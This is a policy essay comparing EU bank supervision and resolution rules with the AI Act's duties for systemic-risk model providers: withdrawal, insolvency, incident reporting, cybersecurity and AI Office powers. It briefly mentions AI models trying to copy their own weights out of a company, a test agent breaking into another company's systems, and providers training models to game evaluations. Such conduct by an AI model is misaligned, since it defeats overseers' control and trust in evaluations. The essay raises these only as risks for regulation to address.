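Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a liability regime for AI developers modeled on the one for nuclear power. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophes up to a limit and would have to carry insurance up to that limit. Trout expects insurers to monitor developers and press them to prevent losses, because the insurers' own money would be at stake.

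Insurers may be unwilling to cover AI risk. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including AIG and W. R. Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some policies. If the EU made cover compulsory and no insurer offered it, the requirement would in effect ban the models unless governments provided the cover. Taxpayers would then bear the largest losses, as they did for banks in 2008.

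## Living wills and plans for the failure or withdrawal of an AI model

Large banks and public authorities plan for a bank's failure so that customers can still make payments and use their deposits while shareholders and creditors take the losses. The AI Act requires no such plan from the provider of a systemic-risk model. The provider must prepare for accidents and misuse, but it doesn't have to explain who would run, guard or replace the model if the provider collapsed or had to withdraw it from the market.

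### Who plans for a bank's failure

In the EU, a living will consists of two documents. The bank writes a recovery plan, which explains how it would save itself after heavy losses, for example by selling a subsidiary. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, writes a resolution plan for each of the euro area's largest banks. Resolution is a procedure for failing banks that would do too much damage in an ordinary bankruptcy. The resolution authority takes control of the bank, often over a weekend, and can sell it or convert its debt into shares. According to an introduction by the SRB, the agency mainly plans and prepares rather than handling crises.

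The SRB also checks the bank's recovery plan for measures that could make a later resolution harder. The regulation that governs the SRB, available on EUR-Lex, requires a resolution plan to explain how the authority would pay for the resolution without emergency central bank loans or extraordinary public money, apart from a dedicated resolution fund. The SRB reviews each resolution plan at least once a year.

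If the SRB finds a substantive obstacle to resolution, the bank normally has four months to propose a remedy. If the remedy is inadequate, the SRB can have national authorities order the bank to sell assets, stop an activity, hold back a new product or change its legal structure. A healthy bank can receive such an order simply because it would be hard to wind down.

The Single Resolution Board's *Resolvability of Banking Union banks* (2026) grades 78 banking groups on how ready they are for resolution. The grades run from "no material issues currently identified" to "impediment", a gap that prevents the SRB from carrying out part of its strategy. In areas where the SRB has not recently changed its guidance, most banks received one of the top two grades, though these results are preliminary. Until now the SRB relied mainly on documents that banks submitted. From the 2026 cycle, it will rely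 mainly on tests of whether banks' preparations work in practice. The SRB also expects banks to keep a permanent, regularly updated store of data for valuing the bank in a crisis, because collecting the data on demand had proved inadequate under stress. Banks have until 2030 to meet the new valuation expectations.

### Wells Fargo's rejected plan

In the United States, the bank writes the resolution plan itself. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, it must explain how it could go through bankruptcy quickly and in an orderly way. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) review the plan.

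In April 2016, the two agencies found that the plans of five large banks would not allow an orderly bankruptcy, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators Issue Determinations on Revised SIFI Resolution Plans* (2016). Four of the banks corrected their plans by October, but the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions* (2016) records that the fifth, Wells Fargo, did not. Its remaining deficiencies concerned the separation of its legal entities and the services they shared, such as IT.

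The agencies restricted Wells Fargo's growth for about four months because of faults in its living will, although the bank was solvent. They barred it from setting up international bank entities and from buying non-bank businesses, CNN (2016) reported. They also threatened to freeze the size of its non-bank business if it missed a deadline in March 2017, and to force it to sell assets if the problems lasted two years. Wells Fargo corrected the faults, and the agencies lifted the restrictions in April 2017, according to the Federal Reserve (2017).

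American reviewers now find much less to criticise. The FDIC's *Agencies Publish Resolution Plan Feedback Letters* (2026) reports no shortcomings in the 2025 plans of the eight largest American banks or of 56 foreign ones. Seay (2026) reports that in June 2026 the FDIC proposed to more than halve the information it collects under a separate planning rule for insured banks, complaining of "lengthy narrative plans". The proposal would also raise that rule's threshold from $50 billion to $100 billion in assets, according to Roland (2026). The law firm Freshfields notes that the Dodd-Frank living will remains unchanged. Bautzer (2026), in *Why watering down resolution plans is a bad idea*, defends resolution planning on the ground that bank failures are inevitable but banking crises are not.

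### The plan the Swiss did not use

Credit Suisse was a G-SIB with a resolution plan, but in March 2023 the Swiss authorities chose not to use it. Under the plan, they would have cancelled the parent company's shares and riskiest bonds and converted roughly 57 billion Swiss francs of other bonds into new shares. The bank would have reopened on Monday 20 March with plenty of capital. Instead, on Sunday 19 March, the government announced that UBS would buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion francs. The state guaranteed a central bank credit line of 100 billion francs and agreed to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's possible losses.

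The authorities had prepared the resolution as an alternative that weekend. But Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements, and the authorities doubted that more capital would stop customers from withdrawing their money. Silicon Valley Bank had failed nine days earlier, and they feared that imposing losses on so many bondholders would spread the panic. American securities law could also have complicated the exchange of bonds for shares.

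The Financial Stability Board concluded in October 2023 that the international approach to resolution was sound and that the planned conversion had been feasible. It also found that authorities need more than one strategy and a public source of emergency cash, and that they need to start work on foreign legal obstacles earlier. In 2024, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry criticised the government for moving too slowly on a state-backed credit facility, which the government then had to create by emergency decree.

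Nobody can know whether the conversion would have worked. The plan gave the authorities an alternative if the talks with UBS failed, but it was mainly meant to replace lost capital, whereas Credit Suisse was losing cash and trust. EU plans could have a similar weakness because they are not allowed to assume emergency central bank loans, which a bank in that position would badly need. The SRB has drawn one of the same lessons and now puts more emphasis on alternative strategies, especially transferring a bank's business to a buyer.

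### A dangerous model that has to be withdrawn

An AI model can fail in three ways: it can prove too dangerous to keep on the market, its provider can run out of money, or the service can stop. The Code of Practice deals best with the first. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a signatory must monitor its model until retiring it from the market, make senior managers responsible for the response to serious incidents, and provide resources that match an incident's severity. It must also have a security team ready to contain and recover from breaches. If the risk becomes unacceptable, the signatory must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. The Commission has been able to order a recall since August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

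But the Code does not require a plan for the withdrawal itself. A signatory need not rehearse it, tell customers how much notice they would get, or decide whether some customers, such as hospitals, should keep access longer than others. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), which is voluntary guidance, goes a little further. It suggests emergency shutdown procedures for large users of cloud computing, including a direct line to the data centre operator, who could physically switch off the hardware.

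Withdrawal also depends on control of the weights, the file of parameters that anyone with suitable hardware can use to run the model. According to the same guidance, a developer that has published its weights or had them stolen cannot shut down the systems that other people build with them. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on borrowing safety mechanisms from other industries, identifies weights that cannot be recalled as the point where the comparison with product recalls fails. A bank's resolution authority has no similar problem, because nobody can copy a bank and keep running it after the authority has closed the original.

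### A provider that runs out of money

The Code requires a signatory to protect its model's weights until it publishes or securely deletes them, unless a more capable model is already available for download. Insolvency does not end this commitment, but the Code does not provide for anyone to take over the work once the company can no longer pay its security staff. Fines would also do little to deter a company that already cannot pay its debts.

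Creditors would want the highest price for the weights. A buyer that put the model on the EU market under its own name would become its provider and owe the Article 55 duties, but one that wanted the weights for its own use outside the EU probably would not. Many leading providers are American, and under American law it may not be clear what the creditors can sell. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) explains that a company's AI assets can combine its own code and data with licensed components, model weights and other companies' infrastructure, which makes it hard to determine what belongs to the bankruptcy estate.

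In *What happens if your neocloud fails?*, Kulp (2026) quotes an expert who expects the assets of a failed neocloud, a company that rents out computing power for AI, to survive under new owners and probably at new prices. The prospect of a sale is reassuring when a computing supplier fails, but transferring a dangerous model to a new owner could itself be hazardous.

Whether customers keep their service when a provider becomes insolvent depends largely on who pays to keep it running. Internet Policy Review's *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?* compares two infrastructure failures. In October 2022, a British court ordered the liquidation of UKCloud, a cloud company that served public bodies. The government provided £20 million to keep it running, and its customers had moved elsewhere by the following February. When the American data centre company Cyxtera entered bankruptcy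 proceedings in 2023, some of its lenders committed up to $200 million, and it reported no interruption. The article defines the "continuity-funding gap" as the difference between the money needed to maintain, move or safely close a service and the money available in time.

Neither company developed frontier models, but their cases show what a provider's plan would need to cover. A bank's resolution authority has a fund and the legal power to transfer the business to a new owner. No EU authority has either for an AI company, so the outcome of a failure would depend on lenders, a bankruptcy court and any government willing to pay.

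### A service that others depend on

A model can also become unavailable for reasons such as a long technical failure or a decision to leave the European market, even if it is not dangerous and has not bankrupted its owner. The AI Act does very little for users in this case. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that the Act and similar rules address whether an AI system is trustworthy, and that a firm can meet all of them while depending on a single model it cannot replace. The Act mentions backup plans as one way to make high-risk AI systems robust, but this concerns individual systems, and most of the rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 or later. Article 55 does not require providers to keep a model available.

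A service can also fail while it still appears to work. Shelby warns that if a provider changes the underlying model, the answers may get worse even though they arrive on time and in the usual format. A bank that monitored only for outages would not notice the decline in quality.

### A bank whose model vanishes overnight

Suppose a bank has built three services on one model, and the provider switches the model off for everyone after discovering that attackers can use it to break into power grids. Shelby sorts such dependencies by what the user can fall back on. A dependency is "substitutable" if another model can take over, "degradable" if the service can continue in a reduced form, and "irreducible" if there is no workable fallback.

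| Service | What the bank has on Wednesday morning | Type of dependency |
|---|---|---|
| Reading new customers' documents | A rival model, after some days of testing | Substitutable |
| Answering customers' questions | A contact centre with limited staff | Degradable |
| Checking payments for fraud and money laundering | Nothing, because it scrapped its old software | Irreducible |

If customers ask 20,000 questions a day and the staff can answer 8,000, 12,000 go unanswered, which is unpleasant but survivable. But without its payment checks, the bank must either delay payments or let them through unchecked. Shelby notes that a bank can create this problem gradually by cutting the staff or software it would need as a fallback. In Shelby's framework, a fallback that exists only in a document does not count as a control.

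EU law already requires banks to prepare for much of the disruption that the failure or withdrawal of an AI model could cause. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, covers AI services along with other technology. A bank needs a tested exit plan that identifies alternatives to any supplier supporting a critical or important function. Before signing a contract, it must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace. It must also test continuity plans for outsourced critical functions. A supervisor who found that a bank had no replacement for the AI model it uses to check payments would have good grounds to object before anything went wrong.

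DORA also requires contracts for these functions to include a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service while the customer moves. This helps if the supplier is ending an unprofitable product, but not if the model is too dangerous to leave running. In that case, the bank has to rely on its continuity plan for the first days.

DORA covers the suppliers themselves only if the EU's financial supervisory agencies designate them as critical. An overseer can then inspect a supplier and make recommendations, and as a last resort national authorities can tell banks to stop using it. The overseer cannot take over a failing supplier or pay to keep it going. The first list of critical suppliers, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no company that mainly develops AI models. DORA does not cover hospitals, which have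 more general continuity duties under EU cybersecurity law.

The EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to remove obstacles to switching providers. But according to the Internet Policy Review article, a customer that exports its data from a proprietary AI service may still lose what the model did with that data, and may have to test a replacement before it can resume the service.

### Whether customers can simply switch

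The best argument against an AI living will is that customers can change models. Several companies sell models of similar ability, and software can route the same request to any of them. Switching also does less harm to a provider's remaining customers than it does in banking, where depositors can leave so easily that the bank fails.

Some evidence supports this. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 chief information officers in 2025 and found that 37% used five or more models. In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of the coding tool Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice. Windsurf stayed in business by finding other suppliers of computing capacity and steering users towards a Google model, though its service suffered for a time.

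Other evidence is less encouraging. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, found in 2025 that only 11% of the businesses it surveyed had changed provider in the previous year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider. They may have stayed because they were satisfied, not because they were unable to switch, but few had recent practice at switching. Replacing a model is also easier in a coding tool whose users choose among models than in a payment check that a bank has spent two years tuning to one model.

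Concentration makes a simultaneous switch harder. In a 2024 survey by British financial regulators, the three outside model providers that firms named most often accounted for 44% of all mentions, up from 18% two years earlier. If a model with 30% of all demand disappeared, its rivals would need to handle about 43% more work to replace it (30 ÷ 70). They could not immediately take over the chips that had run the withdrawn model. If the danger came from a capability that the other leading models shared, those models might have to be withdrawn too.

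Most users of most models could switch to another without a living will, which is a good reason not to copy the bank version in full. But switching does not help users who cannot avoid depending on a particular model, and it does not determine who guards an insolvent provider's weights. A much shorter plan could cover both problems. The provider could set aside enough money to protect or delete its weights, and keep an older, less capable model ready for critical customers. The older model could run on the same chips, which would avoid much of the capacity problem, but the provider would have to pay to maintain it.

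## Incident reporting and cybersecurity

A bank that finds an intruder in its payment system normally has to tell the authorities within a day. The provider of a systemic-risk model has between two and 15 days to report a serious incident, starting only when it learns that its model contributed. The two regimes are closer on cybersecurity, because the Code of Practice contains detailed technical duties. But the Code has no equivalent of the months-long mock attacks that large banks undergo with a public authority involved throughout.

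### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of four outcomes, which Freshfields lists:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
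- serious harm to property or the environment

Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) explains how to report such incidents for high-risk AI systems, but does not cover the separate duty of model providers under Article 55. Providers therefore depend mainly on the Code for the details. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights, to the outcomes listed in the Act's definition. Stolen weights might harm nobody for months, so without this addition a provider could argue that it had nothing to report yet.

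The deadlines that Samwald and colleagues set in the Code depend on the harm:

| Harm | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

A signatory must report even if it only suspects that its model led to the harm, provided the link is reasonably likely. It may miss the deadline only in exceptional circumstances. The Code does not explain why a power cut must be reported sooner than a death. One possible reason is that a disruption or cyberattack may still be spreading when the report arrives.

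The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events and the evidence of the model's role. The company also describes its response and recommends what the authorities should do. It must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution and must include the root cause, the model outputs that contributed to the incident and any safeguards that failed. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken corrective measures, so the company largely controls when the 60 days begin. The company must keep its records for at least five years.

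Signatories must also look for incidents by following media reports, research papers and incident databases, and by giving users and other companies a clear way to report problems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

### Near misses and incidents before release

In the Code, a near miss is a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. If a model gives someone working instructions for a nerve agent and the police arrest him before he makes any, the provider does not have to file an incident report. However, it must update its Model Report if the near miss seriously undermines its case for accepting the model's risks, so the AI Office may still learn of it. If a serious incident follows, the incident report must mention any connected near misses that the provider has detected.

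The Code's reporting commitment covers a model's whole life, including its development. If an AI agent under test breaks into another company's systems, as happened in summer 2026, the developer may have to report it even though the model is not yet on the market. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so a provider could accept this duty under the Code and still deny that the Act imposes it.

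### When a bank's incident is major

DORA, the EU's digital resilience law for finance, requires banks to report "major" incidents affecting their computer systems. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets the thresholds. In general, an incident is major if it affects critical services and meets at least two thresholds. For example, an incident meets one threshold if it affects more than 10% of the clients using a service, or more than 100,000 of them, and another if it lasts longer than 24 hours or puts a critical service out of action for more than two hours. Media coverage is enough to meet the threshold for damage to reputation.

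If a bank's payment app fails for three hours and 150,000 customers cannot use it, the incident is major. If the app fails for only half an hour, the incident may meet only the threshold for clients affected, but it would become major if a newspaper reported it, because press coverage meets a second threshold.

If the same fault causes two small incidents within six months, the bank must assess them together, and they may jointly count as major. Malicious access to a system that supports a critical function always counts as major, even if nobody yet knows what the intruder did.

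The AI Act has no numerical thresholds like those in the banking rules. A provider has to decide for itself when harm to property is "serious", and two providers could reasonably disagree. The banking thresholds are cruder but leave a firm less room to justify not reporting an incident.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets the deadlines for banks:

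- The initial notification is due within four hours of the bank classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the bank becomes aware of it. If the bank only later realises that the incident is major, it has four hours from then.
- The intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the initial notification, even if nothing has changed. The bank must update it when normal business resumes.
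- The final report is due within a month of the latest intermediate report.

The initial notification is short so that staff can concentrate on the incident. It describes what happened, how the bank discovered it and which countries are affected. The intermediate report adds the attacker's methods and the effect on clients, and the final report adds root causes and costs. Banks get no extra time for the first two reports when a deadline falls on a weekend.

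Supervisors use the reports to decide whether to intervene and to stop problems from spreading. If an incident affects other member states, their authorities receive all the details in the bank's reports. Under DORA, banks may, but need not, report threats that have not yet caused an incident.

A bank that uses high-risk AI, for example to assess borrowers, could have to file reports under both the AI Act and DORA. Under the Commission's draft guidance, however, a firm already covered by DORA would report an AI incident under the AI Act only if the incident infringed fundamental rights (Taylor Wessing, 2025).

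### One break-in under both regimes

Suppose a criminal uses a systemic-risk model to find a flaw in a bank's payment system and break in. In the table, the model's provider and the bank each file every report at its deadline.

| Date in 2027 | Bank under DORA | Provider under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March, 09:00 | Discovers the intruder | Knows nothing |
| 13:00 | Classifies the incident as major | |
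| 17:00 | Initial notification | |
| Thursday 4 March, 17:00 | Intermediate report | |
| Wednesday 10 March | | Learns from investigators that the criminal used its model |
| Monday 15 March | | Initial report |
| Monday 22 March | Restores normal service and updates its report | |
| Monday 12 April | | Interim report |
| Thursday 22 April | Final report | |
| Friday 30 April | | Completes its corrective measures |
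| Tuesday 29 June | | Final report |

The financial authorities learn of the break-in after eight hours, and the AI Office after two weeks. For nine of those 14 days the provider does not know that its model was involved, so a shorter deadline would not help much. Forwarding the bank's report to the AI Office would help more, but DORA does not name the AI Office among the authorities that receive it.

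### Which attackers a provider must be able to stop

Under the Code, a signatory must define a Security Goal that names the attackers its defences are meant to stop. These must include at least an outside group and insiders. The outside group is roughly as capable as ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. It already has the infrastructure for major attacks but no access to the company. The insiders include disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have taken jobs there, and AI models that try to copy their own weights out of the company.

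The signatory must add any other attackers it expects, given what its models can do. A foreign intelligence service could easily exceed the €1 million budget, but the Code does not require every signatory to be able to stop state attackers. The standard, which dates from July 2025, is also quickly becoming outdated. Models such as GPT-6.2 Astra can now break into a hardened test network without human help, and a few people with the same budget may soon be able to do what used to take ten professionals.

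The Code is much more specific about the defences. A signatory must keep a register of every device that holds a copy of unreleased weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and decrypt them only into temporary memory. It must limit which people and software have access, and review that access at least every six months. It can replace a listed measure with an alternative that achieves the same objective.

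Some measures against theft rely on the size of a model's weights. A model with 405 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 810 gigabytes. Over a connection that carries 1.25 gigabytes a second, a thief could copy it in about 11 minutes. If the company limits the connection to one megabyte a second, copying takes more than nine days, which gives the security team a realistic chance of noticing.

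The Code requires background checks on people who could get access to unreleased weights, and training in how to recognise and report insider threats. Companies must run models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) to reduce the risk that a model copies itself elsewhere. They must also check training data for signs of tampering.

Independent review is the weakest part. The Code calls for regular outside security reviews where a signatory's own expertise is inadequate, but the signatory judges whether it is. If an outside review takes place, the signatory must normally include the available report in its Model Report, subject to confidentiality.

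### Mock attacks on live banking systems

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), which is DORA's official text, requires selected financial institutions to undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. In these tests, hired attackers imitate the criminals or spies most likely to target that institution. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) describes the procedure:

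1. The bank chooses the critical functions to test and appoints a small control team. Its other staff, including the security staff who will have to defend it, should not know about the test.
2. An outside firm spends about four weeks researching the bank's weak points and its likely attackers.
3. The testers attack the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks. They may deceive staff as well as exploit software. If they get stuck, the control team can help them past an obstacle, with the authority's agreement.
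4. The testers and the defenders replay the attack together, and the bank plans how to fix the weaknesses.

The authority, which for significant banks is the ECB, follows every stage of the test. Its test managers can challenge the testers' proposals, and the authority must approve the most important decisions. Banks under direct ECB supervision must always hire outside testers. Some other institutions may use their own staff but must hire outsiders for every third test. BAUER GROUP's *RTS (EU) 2025/1190*, a corporate compliance guide, puts the typical cost at €150,000 to €500,000. The risk may matter more than the cost, since an attack on live systems can crash them or expose real data.

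The Code also requires frequent mock attacks, but only "as appropriate". The company decides how long they last and whether its defenders know in advance, and the AI Office takes no part. The weakness of the banking test is that it is infrequent. A bank tested in early 2026 might not face another test until 2029, when attackers will have had several new generations of AI models.

### The warning to banks in July 2026

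On 7 July 2026, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) published a warning that frontier AI models could help attackers exploit weaknesses throughout the financial system. The ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026) reports that the board raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June.

The ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) mostly concerns how much time banks have to fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. Human experts used to need days or weeks to turn a flaw into a working attack, and the newest models can do it in minutes or hours. Software makers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before its discoverer publishes it. Banks then test the fix, or patch, before installing it, because a faulty patch can take down a payment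 system. If models find many critical flaws at once, banks will have to choose between leaving some open and installing patches they have barely tested.

Many banks use the same software and suppliers, so one flaw could bring down several at once. This fits Kaufman and Scott's definition of systemic risk, in which many parts fail together, and a frontier model could cause it. The ESRB also thinks criminals will probably obtain such models eventually, possibly by theft, so the Code's rules on protecting model weights matter to banks too. The ESRB expects AI to strengthen defences as well, but only gradually over the next few years.

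The ECB wrote to the banks the same day. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), the chair of its Supervisory Board asked chief executives for an action plan by 31 October 2026. This gave the banks 116 days to write the plan, not to finish the work in it. The ECB wanted banks to patch faster, detect intruders better and check technology suppliers, and then to replace outdated systems. It also told them to fix without delay any security faults that earlier inspections had found. Each bank's supervisory team discusses the plan with the bank and monitors progress, while the ECB compares all the plans and shares its conclusions.

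Later publications suggest that the ECB remains worried. *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a November ECB study that found that even banks with strong security face risks from unequal access to advanced models. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026), published in December, reports calls for the authorities to find "quick and dirty" answers and act on poor patching by large technology companies.

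Neither the warning nor the letter requires anything of AI companies. The ECB can press banks to patch their systems faster, but it cannot make a provider delay a model's release until banks are ready. The AI Office oversees the provider but has no role in checking whether banks have patched.

### Operational duties and paperwork

One way to distinguish operational duties from paperwork is to ask whether a duty would still protect anyone if no official read the resulting document. Encrypting weights, restricting access and isolating models would protect people regardless. A penetration test would too, because it shows the bank's own staff how an attacker could get in. Storing incident records for five years would protect people only if someone used them.

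The value of an initial incident report depends on how fast somebody acts on it. A notice within hours can help supervisors warn other banks during an attack. Five days is too slow for that if an attacker can build a new exploit in minutes, though the report may still lead the AI provider to block the method or restrict the model. Final reports arrive too late to contain the incident and are useful mainly if other companies learn from them.

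The ECB made a similar distinction in July, when it postponed its annual questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027 so that banks could concentrate on urgent security work. AFME, a trade body for banks, had asked the ECB to cancel the questionnaire and delay inspections and penetration tests, because they compete for the same specialists. The request was reasonable for the questionnaire but harder to justify for the penetration tests, which can reveal weaknesses that a bank would otherwise leave out of its action plan.

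The Code's security duties are largely operational as written, but the AI Office has few ways to check whether they work in practice. It relies mainly on the Model Report, in which the provider describes its own defences, and does not routinely observe attempts to breach them.

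## The AI Office, the ECB supervisory system and supervisory colleges

The ECB supervises each large bank through a standing team and sends inspectors into the bank's offices. The AI Office can demand documents from the provider of a systemic-risk model and test the model, with access to its weights if necessary, but it cannot enter the provider's premises to check compliance with Article 55. The ECB also shares the supervision of international banks with foreign authorities, whereas the AI Office has no equivalent authority to work with in the United States, where most leading providers are based.

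### Who decides at the ECB

The 2013 regulation that created the SSM forbids members of the ECB's Supervisory Board to take instructions from governments, EU institutions or anyone else. The board has a chair, a vice-chair, several ECB representatives and members from the national supervisors of every participating country. It drafts decisions, which take effect unless the Governing Council, the ECB's highest body, objects within a set period of no more than ten working days. Because the ECB also sets interest rates, its rules limit the confidential information that supervisors and monetary policy staff may exchange.

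A bank can challenge an ECB decision before the Administrative Board of Review, whose members are independent of the ECB, and before the EU courts. According to the ECB's annual report on supervision (ECB, 2026), the review board gave five opinions in 2025 and each time proposed a decision with the same content as the one under review. The chair of the Supervisory Board answered questions at three regular hearings in the European Parliament that year.

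### How the ECB gets to know a bank

At the start of 2026, the ECB directly supervised 112 banks, each through a joint supervisory team of ECB and national staff. An ECB coordinator leads each team and is usually from a different country than the bank. Coordinators change every few years so that they don't grow too close to the bank. The team plans its examinations a year ahead and gives the bank an outline of the plan. Larger and riskier banks get more attention.

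Much of the team's knowledge comes from data on matters such as capital, bad loans and liquidity, which banks submit at fixed intervals in a common EU format. Supervisors can ask for more when a new risk appears. Since June 2025, the ECB has also asked banks to explain significant revisions to their figures. A bank that keeps correcting its data may not fully understand or control its own risks.

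The ECB also assesses whether new board members are "fit and proper" by checking their experience, reputation, conflicts of interest and available time, and how well they complement the rest of the board. Banks submitted 1,672 cases in 2025, and assessments took 113 days on average. The ECB had concerns in about 41% of its assessments but attached conditions or other provisions to only about 9% of its decisions. Banks usually withdraw a candidate whom the ECB is preparing to reject, and did so 30 times that year.

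These assessments explain why the ECB takes so many decisions. In 2025 it took 2,549 about individual institutions, and 48.8% of them concerned the fitness of managers and board members. Only 4% came from the SREP, which sets capital requirements. The total is a poor measure of how closely the ECB supervises banks, since approving an uncontroversial board member counts as much as raising a bank's capital requirement.

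In 2025, the ECB launched 163 on-site inspections and 77 investigations of internal models, together about two per bank. Credit risk was the most common subject, with 40 inspections, followed by governance with 31 and IT risk with 22. Inspectors can enter a bank's business premises, unannounced if necessary, copy its records and question its staff. The ECB must get a judge's permission before they enter if national law requires it.

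Banks can use their own statistical models, called internal models, to calculate their capital requirements, for example by estimating how many borrowers will default. A bank needs the ECB's permission to start using an internal model for this purpose or to change it materially. The developer of a frontier model needs no such permission, although an error by the developer could do much more harm.

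Inspections and model investigations led to almost 63% of the supervisory measures the ECB issued in 2025. The share is high partly because the ECB inspects areas where it expects to find problems. But it also suggests that a supervisor who only read what banks sent in would miss a great deal.

### The AI Office inside the Commission

The AI Act defines the AI Office as a "function" of the European Commission (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Unlike an EU agency, it has no legal identity or governing board of its own, so its formal decisions are the Commission's. Article 88 of the *EU AI Act* gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise providers of general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. National authorities can only ask the Commission to use this power.

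The AI Office is part of the Commission's department for digital policy. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units, a lead scientific adviser and an adviser on international affairs. The units for AI safety and for regulation and compliance most resemble a supervisor. The other four deal with robotics, innovation policy, AI for societal good, and AI in health and life science.

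The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the scientific panel that advises the office to 60 experts, whom the Commission appoints for renewable two-year terms. Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. According to the recital on Mishcon de Reya's site, the panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the top tier.

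An alert needs the support of a majority of all panel members, or 31 if the panel is full. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. If it asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start only when the alert is complete. The European Commission's rules let the AI Office close an alert without acting and do not require it to explain why, whereas recipients of a European Systemic Risk Board recommendation must explain any decision not to act.

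The panel also depends on the AI Office for confidential information. A request for a provider's documents needs the support of at least a third of the panel's members, and the AI Office then decides whether it is necessary and proportionate. Alerts are therefore most likely to be based on public evidence or the experts' own research.

### From a conversation to a model's weights

The AI Office can investigate a model in steps:

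1. It talks to the provider informally. The European Commission calls these talks "technical compliance dialogues" and describes them as a first tool of choice. They began in 2025, before the office had any formal powers.
2. Under Article 91, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information* reproduces, the Commission can request the documents that the Act requires a provider to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider.
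3. If it is considering an evaluation, the office may hold another structured dialogue, about the provider's internal tests, safeguards and procedures.
4. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the office can evaluate the model through a software interface or other technical means, including access to the source code. It can do so if the documents are insufficient to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level.

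The AI Office can investigate a systemic risk without waiting for an alert, but it must consult the member states' representatives on the AI Board before any evaluation.

When the European Commission evaluates a model, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) lets it demand the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and as much access as the provider's own employees have. Its testers may inspect and change the model's internal state while they use it. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging of the tests, because a provider that saw the testers' questions could train the model to do well on them.

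If a Model Report stated that a model refuses nearly every request for help with dangerous pathogens, the AI Office could request the underlying results. If those were too thin, it could ask outside experts to try to get round the refusals. The experts could also test a version without safeguards to see how much harm someone who got past them could do. Such an evaluation would provide an independent check on the signatory's own tests.

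The Commission may have difficulty finding suitable experts. It must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Christoph (2026) warns in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that very few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, and that the most experienced have probably gained some of that experience by working with providers.

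### Premises, staff and the 2026 amendment

Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 lets the AI Office enter a provider's premises, compel individual employees to answer questions, or place officials in the company. The Commission's July rules for evaluations do not change this. Employee-level access covers the model and its systems, but not meetings or paper files. The ECB can send its teams into banks, though it does not station them there permanently.

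The Digital Omnibus, which the Parliament adopted by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, does give the AI Office a power to enter premises, but for AI systems such as ChatGPT and not for the models underneath them. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the new rules, which make the AI Office the only supervisor under the AI Act of two groups of systems:

- systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's own provider or another company in the same group
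- systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, or that are themselves such a service

The first group has exceptions for areas with their own specialised authorities, including critical infrastructure, law enforcement, the courts and some uses in finance. The AI Office already had powers over systems whose provider also developed the model. The amendment made these powers exclusive and extended them to company groups and large platforms.

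In an inspection of such a system, officials can enter the company's business premises in the EU, copy its records, ask staff for explanations and seal rooms. If the company resists, national authorities must help the officials and can bring in the police. As with the ECB's inspections, a judge must give permission where national law requires it.

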